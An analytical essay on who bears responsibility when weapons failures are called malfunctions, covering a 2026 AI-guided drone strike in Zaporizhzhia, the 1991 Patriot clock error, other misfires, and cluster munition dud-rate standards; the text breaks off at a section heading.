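# Who answers when an autonomous weapon's failure is called a malfunction

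## What does it mean to call a weapon's failure a malfunction?

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. When such a weapon kills the wrong people, its users may say that it malfunctioned, meaning that it departed from what its makers designed or specified it to do. Armies and governments have long said this about ordinary missiles, bombs and shells, and it has often moved blame away from the people who fired them. A newer question is whether it should do the same when a weapon's targeting behaviour comes from training data, and since the summer of 2026 there has been a real case to test this on.

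### The strike at Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone, a Molniya, flew towards a filling station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, hit a wall and exploded. The same day, RBC-Ukraine's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* (2026) reported two dead and nine injured. Later reports give three dead, whom The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

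The fullest account is Kramer's (2026) New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, which draws on interviews with Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. Human operators had programmed the drone to fly to that station. Once it was close, onboard software was meant to pick the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to recognise. On the approach, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

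Investigators who took apart Molniya drones from Zaporizhzhia found cameras but no antennas, so no pilot could have steered them by radio. They also found a Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that the American chip company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. It was unencrypted, so Ukrainian officials could look at the terrain images that kept the drone on course and at code that listed the kinds of object it would attack. That code is the strongest evidence that the drones chose their own targets. The fatal drone and the five or so around it sent out no radio signals, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna or radio signals either.

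Nearly all of this comes from one side in a war. Nvidia confirmed only that the Times had photographed its product, and the photographs show modules from two drones that came down without exploding. The news outlet Meduza pointed out in its summary, *NYT* (2026), that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Still, the account is detailed and fits a pattern. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes an earlier Russian drone, the V2U, that also lacked the parts an operator would need to control it and appeared to select targets independently. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the same centre, told Kramer that the July strike would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

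The drone may have malfunctioned, in that its operators wanted it to reach a tank and it flew into a wall. Or someone who decided on the attack may have made a mistake of fact, which is a false belief about the target, such as thinking that army lorries filled up at that station. Or someone may have committed misconduct, which is a deliberate, reckless or negligent breach of duty, by sending an experimental weapon into a city to a place where civilians buy fuel.

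These answers differ mostly in how far back they begin. The first covers the last seconds of a flight. The second goes back to the planning, and the third to a decision made weeks earlier, since Ukraine dates the Russian trials over Zaporizhzhia to May. All three could be true at once, so a finding of malfunction does little to settle who is to blame.

The choice of target makes this plainer, because Russia was deliberately attacking filling stations that summer. RFE/RL's *Russia Targets Ukrainian Gas Stations With Drone Strikes* (2026) reports that Russian forces destroyed more than 150 of them in three months with another drone, the Geran-2. On 27 June the Russian defence ministry announced hits on two stations near Zaporizhzhia, according to the state broadcaster's reporter Mamaev (2026) in *Российские войска ударили дронами по двум АЗС в районе Запорожья*. *Son 12 günde Ukrayna ordusunun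 kullandığı 37 akaryakıt istasyonu imha edildi* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik Türkiye, cites ministry figures of at least 37 stations hit between 25 June and 7 July. The stated reason was that the stations supplied Ukraine's army, and the stated aim was to cripple its transport. The ministry's entry for 6 July lists three stations in the neighbouring Dnipropetrovsk region and none in Zaporizhzhia.

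Ukrainian air defence officials, however, told Kramer that Russia aimed its trial drones at civilian objects such as fuel pumps and propane tanks, and at military recruitment centres. If the station on 6 July served only motorists, the attack was already unlawful when the drone was launched. An accurate hit on the tanks would have been just as unlawful as the crash, and quite possibly deadlier.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

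States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for the US Congress. One of the two definitions most used in practice comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross, whose 2021 position describes them as weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. After a person launches the weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile". The user therefore does not choose the specific target and may not know what it will be, or exactly when and where the strike will happen. According to the Ukrainian account, the profile at Zaporizhzhia was the appearance of a propane tank.

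The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets" without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only those targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has already selected. A homing missile that a pilot locks onto a particular tank is semi-autonomous.

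Whether the Molniya was autonomous depends on what counts as its target. If the target was the propane tank, software selected it and the weapon was autonomous. If the target was the filling station, a person selected it and the software only chose where on the site to strike. A government that wanted to blame the machine would prefer the first reading, because on the second a person had already made the choice that matters most in law. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 commentary in Just Security, criticizes the conflation of such categories, and this case suggests that the confusion has consequences. Most reports treat the drone as fully autonomous because no human made the final selection. Until now both armies had used machine vision at scale only for the last stretch of an attack, after a pilot had picked the target.

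To build a system that selects targets, developers collect thousands of images and label what each one contains. A program called a neural network turns the pixels of an image into a score for each category through a long series of multiplications and additions involving many adjustable numbers. At first the scores are close to random. After each batch of images, an algorithm compares the scores with the labels and adjusts every number slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the network also scores new images well, provided they resemble the old ones. Developers don't write a rule for what a propane tank looks like. The images need not be photographs. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute told Kramer that the developers had trained the Zaporizhzhia drone "in virtual reality".

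In flight, the network gives each object in the camera's view a score *s* between 0 and 1 for "propane tank". In a typical design, the weapon attacks if *s* ≥ *t*, where *t* is a confidence threshold that a person set beforehand. Suppose testers show the software 1,000 objects, of which 50 are propane tanks. With the threshold at 0.5, it picks out 45 of the tanks but also 95 other objects, so about two thirds of its attacks would be wrong. With the threshold at 0.9, it picks out only 30 tanks and 5 other objects, so one attack in seven would be wrong. Raising the threshold reduces false targets but increases missed tanks, and no setting in this example eliminates both errors.

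The score measures only how closely an object resembles a propane tank. It does not take into account whether the station fuels the army or whether a student is standing next to the tank. A score of 0.9 also does not mean that the software is right nine times in ten, unless someone has checked such scores against real outcomes.

### Five kinds of failure

People use "malfunction" loosely for almost any bad outcome with a machine in it. At least five different things can lie behind the word.

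A weapon can fail because a part breaks. Some of the AI-guided Molniyas came down in Zaporizhzhia without exploding, which a dead fuze could explain. The software can also contain a fault, as when a programmer confuses metres with feet and an aircraft that should fly at 100 metres flies at 30. Finally, the design can be bad even if every part and every line of code does what the engineers intended. For example, a drone with only a single forward camera to sense obstacles will eventually hit a building while turning.

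A learned targeting error is a wrong target choice caused by what a system learned in training, rather than by a broken part or faulty code. If every fuel tank in the training images was a white cylinder lying on its side, the network may rate a parked milk tanker as a likely match. The remaining kind of failure is a human mistake in the information given to a working system. For example, an intelligence officer marks a station as an army fuel point months after the army stopped using it, and the drone hits it as planned.

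If a malfunction is a departure from design or specification, the broken part and the coding fault clearly qualify. The officer's error clearly does not, since the weapon worked as designed. Whether a design flaw qualifies depends on what the specification required. A drone that hits a wall because it cannot avoid buildings is performing as designed unless its specification required it to avoid them. The learned targeting error is hard to classify because it is often unclear what a trained system's specification is.

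The published reports do not establish which of these brought the drone down at Zaporizhzhia. The cause could have been a jammed control surface, a bug, a poor design or a route that an operator had plotted too close to the building. A trained vision system might also have misread the gap beside the wall, which would be a learned error of steering. The reports do not describe a learned error of targeting, and nobody has suggested that the software mistook the wall, or the people beneath it, for a propane tank. The case drew attention to machines choosing their targets, but as far as anyone has shown, the drone failed to steer round a building.

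### How the Pentagon describes failure

Directive 3000.09 is policy, not law, and binds only the US military, but it is one of the few official texts with a detailed vocabulary for what can go wrong. The version described here dates from January 2023 and may soon change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The update was still pending in late July.

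One stated purpose of the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons is to make failures that could lead to "unintended engagements" less likely and less harmful. The department defines failure as any real or perceived loss of a function the system should have, or any inability to perform "as intended or designed". This is much broader than malfunction. The Federation of American Scientists quoted the directive's list of causes of failure when the first version appeared in 2012, and malfunctions are just one entry, alongside human error, problems between operator and machine, coding errors, lost communications and enemy cyber attacks.

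Under the American wording, "intended or designed", a weapon that falls short of either standard has failed. A drone that attacks the milk tanker has not done what its users intended, so the department can call the attack a failure without settling whether the drone did what its engineers designed it to do, which is open to argument.

An unintended engagement is a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including harm to bystanders beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The definition depends on what people intended, so a weapon that works perfectly can still produce an unintended engagement. A deliberate attack on a civilian filling station does not count as one merely because it was unlawful, since someone meant to hit the station. The deaths at the wall would probably count as unintended,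 but a direct hit on the tanks would not, unless the harm to people nearby went beyond the limits above.

The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or request instructions from the operator. A drone with no antenna can't contact its operator, so its only option is to break off.

### The rules on attack, and who might answer

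International humanitarian law, which governs how armed conflicts are fought, has three rules that matter in nearly every such case. Both Russia and Ukraine have accepted them by joining the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions.

Distinction is the rule that attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object becomes a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage. A filling station that fuels army vehicles may pass that test. But the Russian ministry's explanation concerned dozens of stations, and the test applies to each one separately. When in doubt about an object that normally serves civilians, the attacker must presume it is civilian.

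Precautions in attack is the duty to do everything feasible to verify targets and spare civilians. It covers the choice of weapon as well as target, so it applies to the decision to try out an experimental drone among apartment buildings. It also requires those in charge to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military, but nobody could have called the Molniya back.

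Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. So even a genuine army fuel point may be unlawful to attack when the forecourt is full of civilians.

Compliance with all three rules depends on what people knew, or should have found out, before and during the attack, which is why a plea of malfunction carries legal weight. A commander who aims at a real military objective, takes every feasible precaution and then loses the missile because a cable snaps has probably broken none of them. The same malfunction would not excuse a commander who aimed at civilians.

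Four parties may have to answer when the plea of malfunction fails, and sometimes when it succeeds. The state whose forces used the weapon answers to other states, under rules on state responsibility that do not always depend on its intent. The commander who ordered the attack, or approved the weapon for it, answers for that decision and in some circumstances for the crimes of subordinates. The operator who programmed the route and launched the drone answers for what they knew about the target and the weapon. The maker answers, if at all, for how it designed, trained and tested the system. At Zaporizhzhia, even the maker's identity is unclear. CSIS traces the Molniya to quick experiments by civilian engineers outside the formal arms industry, and the computer inside it was a consumer product that Nvidia says it does not sell in Russia.

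## Who answered when ordinary weapons misfired?

None of the five weapons in this section was trained on data, unlike the drone at Zaporizhzhia. In each case, the first official explanation can be compared with what came out later, and in the oldest case the arithmetic behind the failure is public.

### The Patriot at Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A nearby Patriot missile battery, meant to shoot down Scuds, never fired. An early explanation was that the Scud had flown faster than usual and exceeded limits in the Patriot's software. It appeared in an Aviation Week article that June, which Orr (1991) summarised in an online post, *Patriot info*. The main public account is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which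 audits the US government for Congress. GAO investigators traced the failure to the way the Patriot's computer kept time.

When a Patriot's radar detects an object that could be a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be next and searches only that patch of sky, called the range gate. If the object appears there, the computer treats it as a Scud and keeps tracking it. The prediction depends on the object's speed and the time since the last radar detection, so an error in that time makes the predicted position wrong.

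The clock counted time in whole tenths of a second. To convert the count to seconds, the computer multiplied it by one tenth, which has no exact form in binary, just as a third has none in decimals. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it cut off the remaining digits and used a value that was too small by about 0.000000095. The clock therefore fell behind by about 0.000000095 seconds with each count. After an hour, or 36,000 counts, it was 0.0034 seconds slow. After a hundred hours it was about 0.34 seconds slow, and a Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time.

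GAO published the error and the resulting shift of the range gate for several running times:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours. These distances imply a missile flying at about 2,000 metres per second, faster than the 3,750 miles per hour (about 1,680 metres per second) that GAO gives for a Scud. At GAO's speed, the last figure would be about 575 metres. The outcome would be the same, because the system loses its target after about 20 hours, when the shift is much smaller.

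An incomplete repair made an old and mostly harmless flaw in the Patriot's timekeeping dangerous, as the computer scientist Robert Skeel explained in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*. The clock ran slightly slow, but the computer only subtracted one recent time from another, so nearly the same error was in both and should have canceled out. When programmers adapted the Patriot to fast missiles, they added a more accurate time conversion but did not put it everywhere the program needed it. The computer then subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, and the errors no longer canceled.

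The Army knew about the shift two weeks before the attack. On 11 February, the office in Alabama that managed the Patriot received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours of running. Officials there told GAO that the system cannot track a Scud once the shift reaches 50 percent. Because the shift grows in proportion to running time, it reaches that limit after 20 hours. Army officials never made this calculation. They thought the Israeli experience was atypical and assumed that other users did not run their batteries continuously for eight hours or more.

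They corrected the software quickly, releasing a new version on 16 February. On 21 February they sent Patriot users a message warning that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and promising the new version. They did not specify how many hours counted as very long. A 100-hour run that ended on the 25th must have begun at about the time they sent this warning. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack, and officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging wartime transport.

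The correction came late, but the crew could have managed without it by restarting the Patriot, which takes 60 to 90 seconds and sets the clock back to zero. Three restarts a day would have taken less than five minutes and kept the shift at or below the 20 percent that the Israelis had measured. But the crew had no instruction specifying how long the system could run before it needed a restart.

Some things count in the Army's favour. Nobody had used the Patriot against Scuds before, and its engineers had designed it to shoot down aircraft in Europe, where it would move often and run for only a few hours in one place. The Army modified the software six times during the conflict, and each change meant shutting a battery down for an hour or two. But American commanders chose not to attach their portable data recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The Israelis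 attached theirs, and the data revealed the problem.

"Malfunction" fits this case only loosely. The code contained a fault, but the system worked for the few hours its designers expected it to run at a time, and the Army was running it for much longer. GAO blamed no individual, but that is weak evidence that no one was at fault. The congressional subcommittee had asked whether software was the cause and what the Army had done to correct the problem, not who should have sent a better warning.

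### A gun that turned on its own side

On 12 October 2007, during a live-fire exercise at the South African army's training ground at Lohatlha, an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun with twin 35-millimetre barrels swung round and fired on soldiers, killing nine and wounding 14. An army spokesman, Kwena Mangope, said the army assumed there was a mechanical problem and the gun seemed to have jammed before it opened fire. Because a computer can aim guns of this type, some foreign reports called it a robot cannon, and people debating autonomous weapons still cite the accident as an early case of software killing people.

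In January 2008 the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, gave the official inquiry's more ordinary explanation, that a mechanical failure, reportedly a small sheared pin, had caused the deaths. On that finding, the weapon malfunctioned in the plainest sense, because a part broke.

Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on upgrades to South African air-defence guns, doubted that a mechanical fault was the whole story. Shortly after the accident, he told the press that he had seen a gun go out of control several times during trials in the 1990s, and that it had knocked down one of the poles that testers had put up with a rope to stop it swinging. He may have been remembering a different fault, and his account doesn't disprove the finding about the pin. But if the people responsible for these guns had seen one swing loose before, they had a reason to ask where neighbouring crews should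 stand and what would physically stop the barrels from reaching them, and the answers would be the same whether a pin or a program failed.

### India's stray missile

India changed its explanation for firing a missile into Pakistan after five months. On 9 March 2022, a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India and Russia developed together, flew roughly 125 kilometres into Pakistan and damaged a wall in a residential area. *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (Kimball, 2022) notes that the missile was unarmed and hurt nobody, and that Pakistan did not fire back. But both countries have nuclear weapons, so the accident could have ended much worse.

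Two days later the Indian defence ministry stated that "a technical malfunction led to the accidental firing" during routine maintenance. It called the incident deeply regrettable and announced a high-level inquiry, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). Pakistan called for a joint investigation, as The Jerusalem Post's *Pakistan demands joint probe into 'accidental' India missile fire* (2022) reported, but India conducted the inquiry itself.

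By May investigators had shifted their attention from the missile to the people around it. An air force source told Janes (2022), the defence publisher, that they were focusing on the actions of a group captain, a rank equivalent to colonel. On 23 August the air force announced that three officers had departed from standard operating procedures and were mainly responsible, and that the government had dismissed them with immediate effect, as DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* reported. The three included a commanding officer of the BrahMos unit, according to ThePrint (2022).

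The air force later explained what the officers had failed to do in its reply to a case before the Delhi High Court. The Defence Space's *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan* quotes the key passages. A road convoy carrying the missiles was due to move as part of an inspection. The missiles' "combat connectors", the cables that join them to the launcher's electrical system for firing, should have been unplugged first. They "remained connected to the junction box", and the air force faulted the convoy commander for not making sure they were disconnected.

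The Indian news site The Quint asked why the first statement spoke of a technical malfunction if officers had broken procedure, and whether the two were connected. They may well have been. A cable left in its socket explains how the missile could fire, but it doesn't fully explain the launch, since one would expect a launcher to need a command as well, and a launch without one would itself be a technical fault. The first statement could therefore have been true and still have misled everyone who heard it, because it left out the part that a person controlled. The ministry may also not have known about that part in March. It had two days, Pakistan was angry, and it had a strong interest in calling the launch an accident. The word "malfunction" was the quickest way to assure Pakistan that the launch was unintended.

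### The water point in Gaza

On 13 July 2025 an Israeli strike hit people collecting water in Nuseirat, in central Gaza. It killed ten, six of them children, according to medical staff at the hospital that received them. The Israeli army said it had aimed at a member of the armed group Islamic Jihad and that a technical error caused the munition to land dozens of metres from its target. It expressed regret for harm to uninvolved civilians and said it was reviewing the incident.

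The statement may be accurate. Guided munitions do sometimes miss, for example because a fin jams or a guidance unit loses its signal. But the army did not give the details an outsider would need to check the claim: what the error was, what kind of munition it had used, and how often that kind misses.

If the army's claim is entirely true, it did not aim at the people queuing for water, but the attack may still have been unlawful. The queue stood only dozens of metres from where the army says it was aiming, and the rules on precautions in attack and proportionality concern the people near a target as well as the target itself. Those who planned the strike should have known that a crowd gathers where there is water, and that a munition can miss by that distance. The technical error is a strong defence if they looked and the street was empty, but if they didn't look, it mainly affected which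 civilians died, not whether anybody had been careful.

### A defect that soldiers had met before

The Israeli army's Atalef is a small explosive drone that an operator flies into a target by remote control. On 24 September 2026 two reservists, Nadav Kali and Ofek Moalem, launched two of them from a military post near Beit Hanoun in northern Gaza. The first reached its target, but the second crashed inside the post and exploded, killing both men. The next day the military said that the second drone had malfunctioned and that investigators were considering possible causes, including interference with its communications (Ben Kimon, 2026, *2 IDF reservists killed after drone malfunctions, explodes in Gaza*).

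Within three days, Israel National News' *They tried to move it to safety* (2026), drawing on army radio, reported that the drone had probably hit a cable or pole during takeoff and fallen onto a canopy. The operators switched off the remote control, after which the charge is not supposed to explode. They then picked up the drone and carried it out to protect the other soldiers in the post. Nobody had called a bomb disposal team, and the drone exploded in the operators' hands.

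Flying into a cable isn't necessarily a malfunction, but the explosion with the remote control off was one, because the safety mechanism should prevent that. If it had been the first such explosion, calling it a malfunction might have settled the question of who was responsible.

The fatal accident was apparently not the Atalef drone's first failure. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF drone involved in recent fatal accident has history of failures* relays a report by the Israeli broadcaster N12 that Atalefs had failed to detonate at least seven times before, and that in three further incidents in 2025 they had exploded while soldiers examined them. After investigating, the army's specialist engineering unit, Yahalom, told soldiers not to approach or move a fallen drone and to call bomb disposal instead. Ben Kimon and Green Shaulov (2026) report in *צה"ל עצר שימוש ברחפנים תוקפים אחרי האסון* that a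 similar drone with its explosive charge turned up in July 2026 near Nahal Oz, an Israeli community beside the Gaza border. They add that drones had injured Israeli soldiers in several incidents during the war, and that the army kept using them because it badly needed them.

A rule of thumb from American civil law helps to show why such a history matters. In 1947 the judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of the accident and *L* the loss if it happens. An Israeli military inquiry would not use this formula, but the same reasoning applies. Before 2025 a soldier could reasonably have put *P* close to zero for a fallen Atalef with its remote control off. If N12's ten incidents were the only ones, *P* was afterwards about three in ten. The real figure is probably lower, since soldiers are more likely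 to report a drone that explodes than one that doesn't. But even if *P* were one in a hundred, clearing the area and waiting for a disposal team would be a small burden compared with that risk to two lives.

It is harder to say whose negligence it would be. Kali and Moalem broke the instruction, if it had ever reached them. Israel National News describes them as certified and experienced operators. Walla's *אלתורים מסוכנים* (2026) treats the accident as a sign of wider problems: thousands of drones rushed into service, operators without proper certification, and dangerous improvisation in the field. If the instruction never reached the post, the fault lies with whoever should have passed it on. If it did, whoever decided to keep flying a drone whose safety mechanism had failed, and to rely on a written warning, may still be at fault. Soldiers with a live charge above their comrades' heads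 will be tempted to move it despite the warning. Commanders can reply that the drone was saving lives elsewhere and that every explosive weapon sometimes fails to go off.

The army halted all attack drones for 48 hours, then extended the halt to 4 October. The chief of staff appointed a team under a brigadier general to investigate. By then the army thought Hamas was unlikely to have interfered, because nothing suggested it had the means, according to Ben Kimon (2026) in *IDF extends attack-drone freeze after explosion killed two reservists*. That narrowed the possible explanations to the drone and the people responsible for it.

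### Which facts moved the blame

Engineering alone did not settle who was at fault in any of these cases. A sheared pin, a truncated number and a connected cable are only physical causes. People looked past them because there was evidence that somebody had known of the danger, skipped a required step, or not carried out a check that would have caught the problem.

The clearest punishment followed India's launch, which hurt nobody. The inquiry could point to a written procedure and to the officers who should have followed it. At Dhahran, where 28 people died, the Army had had a warning for two weeks, but it referred to "very long run times", which was too vague for any crew to disobey. The vagueness protected the crew from blame, and also the people who wrote the warning, as long as nobody asked why it was vague. This gives armies an incentive to keep safety rules vague, because the more exact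 a rule is, the easier it is to show that someone broke it. But a nuclear-armed neighbour was also demanding answers from India, and five incidents are too few to separate the effect of that pressure from the effect of a clear procedure.

Rules also tend to push blame downwards, towards the last person to touch the weapon. A convoy commander and two soldiers carrying a drone are easier to find than the people who accepted a weapon with a known flaw. Those people are further from the event, and they usually had reasons that sounded good at the time.

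A serious argument against looking for culprits at all rests on the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that grave accidents are inevitable in systems that are complex and "tightly coupled", meaning that trouble in one part spreads to the next before anyone can step in. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), applies this view to autonomous weapons and warns that careful design and disciplined crews may not be enough. On this view, dismissing three officers changes little, and fear of dismissal may lead others to hide their mistakes.

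The argument fits these incidents badly, however. The Patriot's error grew at a constant rate, so it was easy to predict. Someone could have prevented the BrahMos launch by unplugging a cable, and the Atalef had reportedly exploded in the same way three times. Perrow's theory may suit future weapons better, but it would hardly excuse the people who field them. A commander who uses a type of weapon knowing that it will eventually kill the wrong people has accepted that risk on behalf of anyone nearby.

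## How often may a weapon fail before its use is unlawful?

The law of war does not set a general failure rate above which a weapon becomes unlawful. All types of weapons sometimes fail, so an army that had to avoid every failure could not fight. Governments have come closest to agreeing on a maximum failure rate for cluster munitions, which fail in large numbers and leave unexploded submunitions on the ground as evidence.

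### How to measure a dud rate

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small explosive charges, called submunitions or bomblets. Bomblets that fail to explode are called duds and can kill anyone who disturbs them, sometimes decades later. The dud rate is the number of duds divided by the number of bomblets that came down.

On a test range, it is easy to count both the munitions fired and those that fail. In 2006 the Norwegian army fired 192 artillery shells onto a range at Hjerkinn. Each shell held 49 M85 bomblets, an Israeli design that governments widely regarded as the most reliable of its kind. Sensors recorded the time and place of every explosion, and soldiers searched for unexploded bomblets. Of the 9,408 bomblets, 104 had not exploded, a dud rate of 1.11 percent.

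The number of bomblets fired in a war is hard to establish because the army that fired them rarely publishes it. Israel released no figures for the M85 bomblets it fired into southern Lebanon in the summer of 2006, so King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, worked out the number from the debris. Each shell leaves an empty casing and a base unit, so counting these parts gives the number of shells. At a site near the village of Aytarun, they counted 19 duds and the remains of at most four shells, which would have carried 196 bomblets, for a dud rate of nearly 10 percent. The rates at two other sites were 11.5 and 12.2 percent.

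The three sites are a small, nonrandom sample. The investigators could study only places where someone had already reported duds, so they would have missed any shell whose bomblets all exploded. But this bias probably explains little of the gap. If the true rate were 1 percent and bomblets failed independently, about 39 percent of shells would leave at least one dud, and the average rate among those shells would be only 2.6 percent. The investigators also left out shells that had failed to open properly. Including three such shells at one site, which had left 43 duds, would have doubled that site's rate to 25 percent. The lowest estimate came from another clearance group, which put the rate at one site at 1.5 to 3 percent but expected to find more duds in a fuller search.

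The fuze partly explains the gap. As an M85 falls, a ribbon unfurls and unscrews a small striker, and the bomblet's spin throws a slide sideways to line up the detonator. This arms the bomblet. When it hits the ground, the striker should set off the detonator. If it doesn't, a slow-burning charge should set off the same detonator a few seconds later. This backup, called a self-destruct mechanism, was the main reason for thinking the M85 safe. But it works only if the bomblet has armed, and if the detonator is faulty, both methods fail.

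At Hjerkinn the bomblets fell on flat, hard gravel, which is ideal for setting off a fuze on impact. The backup came into play for only 35 of the 9,408 bomblets, and it failed nine times. Without it, the dud rate would have been 1.38 percent instead of 1.11, so the test provided very little evidence about the feature that mattered most. On mud or snow, many more bomblets would have depended on the backup. Duds also occur when trees catch the ribbons, old charges burn badly, or tired crews set fuzes wrongly. A stronger propellant charge damages more fuzes because it makes the shell fly and spin faster. The dud rate was 0.92 percent with the weaker of the two charges that the Norwegians used and 1.47 percent with the stronger one, and some other armies' guns can fire an even stronger charge.

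Conditions in Lebanon were fairly good for the M85, with mostly hard ground and trained crews who were not under return fire. The failure rate would probably have been higher on soft ground or with badly stored shells.

British forces fired 102,802 M85 bomblets in southern Iraq in 2003, and their commanders assumed a dud rate of 0.74 percent. Knut Furunes, a bomb disposal expert who worked there, remembered two to four duds per shell, or 4 to 8 percent. Even the official rate would have meant about 760 duds. Each dud was a malfunction, because the bomblets were designed to explode. But a commander who fires a hundred thousand bomblets knows that hundreds will fail, and so cannot call the overall result an accident.

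### The American one percent standard

In January 2001 the US defense secretary, William Cohen, ordered that submunitions going into full production from the 2005 budget year should have a dud rate below 1 percent. The order did not apply to weapons already in the stockpile. *Time to Take Stock*, a 2005 Human Rights Watch briefing, put that stockpile at about 728 million submunitions, of which 30,990 had self-destruct devices.

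It is not clear why Cohen chose 1 percent. Richard Moyes, of the British campaign group Landmine Action, suspected that producers and armies had settled on the lowest failure rate they could reach in tests, without asking how it related to civilian harm. That would explain the round figure, but Moyes was campaigning for a ban and offered no document to support his suspicion.

In June 2008 the Pentagon extended the standard from buying cluster munitions to using them. Under the new policy, American forces could use only those that left less than 1 percent of their submunitions unexploded after 2018, with no waivers. Until then, a combatant commander, one of the senior officers who direct American operations in a region, had to approve the use of any others.

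The Pentagon had promised to give up cluster bombs that did not meet the 1 percent standard, but it abandoned the deadline in November 2017, thirteen months before it would have taken effect. A spokesman, Tom Crosson, said the military had been unable to produce cluster bombs that met the standard, according to Robert Burns's news report at the time. The new policy again allowed commanders to approve the older weapons in extreme situations and set no date for replacing them. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024) adds that new purchases must still meet the standard or have "advanced features" that reduce the risk from duds.

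The 2017 policy was still the latest in March 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026). That month Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads American forces in the Middle East, condemned Iran for using an "inherently indiscriminate type of munition". Meanwhile, the United States was buying a new cluster munition, the XM1208, an artillery shell with nine submunitions. Jacobs and Houlahan (2026), two members of Congress, wrote to the defense secretary about the contract with the Israeli company Tomer. The purchase was reportedly worth $210 million, and the contract allowed for up to $829 million. They asked for the shell's dud rate and the test conditions behind it, without which, as the M85 showed, the rate means little.

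A separate American law on exports prohibits the sale or transfer of cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1 percent. In *Statement on Cluster Munitions*, Senator Welch (2026) said in September that the law was still in force. President Biden nevertheless sent cluster munitions to Ukraine starting in 2023, using his power to waive such restrictions.

The export law limits the share of submunitions that remain unexploded "after arming", so on a literal reading a bomblet that jams before it arms doesn't count. Only nine of the 104 duds at Hjerkinn had armed, which would give the M85 a rate of about 0.1 percent, well within the limit. In Lebanon, about half of the duds from shells that opened normally had armed, which suggests a rate of around 5 percent, well above it. Unarmed duds aren't safe either. When Norwegian testers turned some of them in a cement mixer for up to half an hour to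 imitate rough handling, about one in five exploded.

### What one percent leaves on the ground

The M26 is an American artillery rocket with 644 submunitions. A full launcher carries 12 rockets, so it can scatter 12 × 644 = 7,728 submunitions in one attack. The number of duds depends on whose rate one uses:

| Dud rate | Origin of the rate | Duds from one full launcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | American standard | 77 |
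| 5% | Pentagon report to Congress, 2004 | 386 |
| 16% | Lower end of an earlier study | 1,236 |
| 25% | Clearance experts' estimate, Lebanon | 1,932 |

The two middle rates are for the M26 and come from Human Rights Watch's 2005 briefing. The last comes from the group's *Flooding South Lebanon* and is an average for many of the submunitions that Israel fired in 2006, not for the M26 alone. But clearance teams in Lebanon found the M26's submunition, the M77, more often than any other type. At the field rate, one launcher leaves 25 times as many duds as the standard would allow.

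The danger to people living nearby depends on the number of duds a weapon leaves, which its failure rate alone doesn't show. *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), by Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears unexploded weapons, illustrates this with an American missile that comes in two versions, one with a single warhead and one with 950 submunitions. If 10 percent of the warheads and submunitions failed to explode, 500 missiles of the first kind would leave 50 duds, and 500 of the second kind would leave 47,500.

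### Why the 2008 convention banned the weapon

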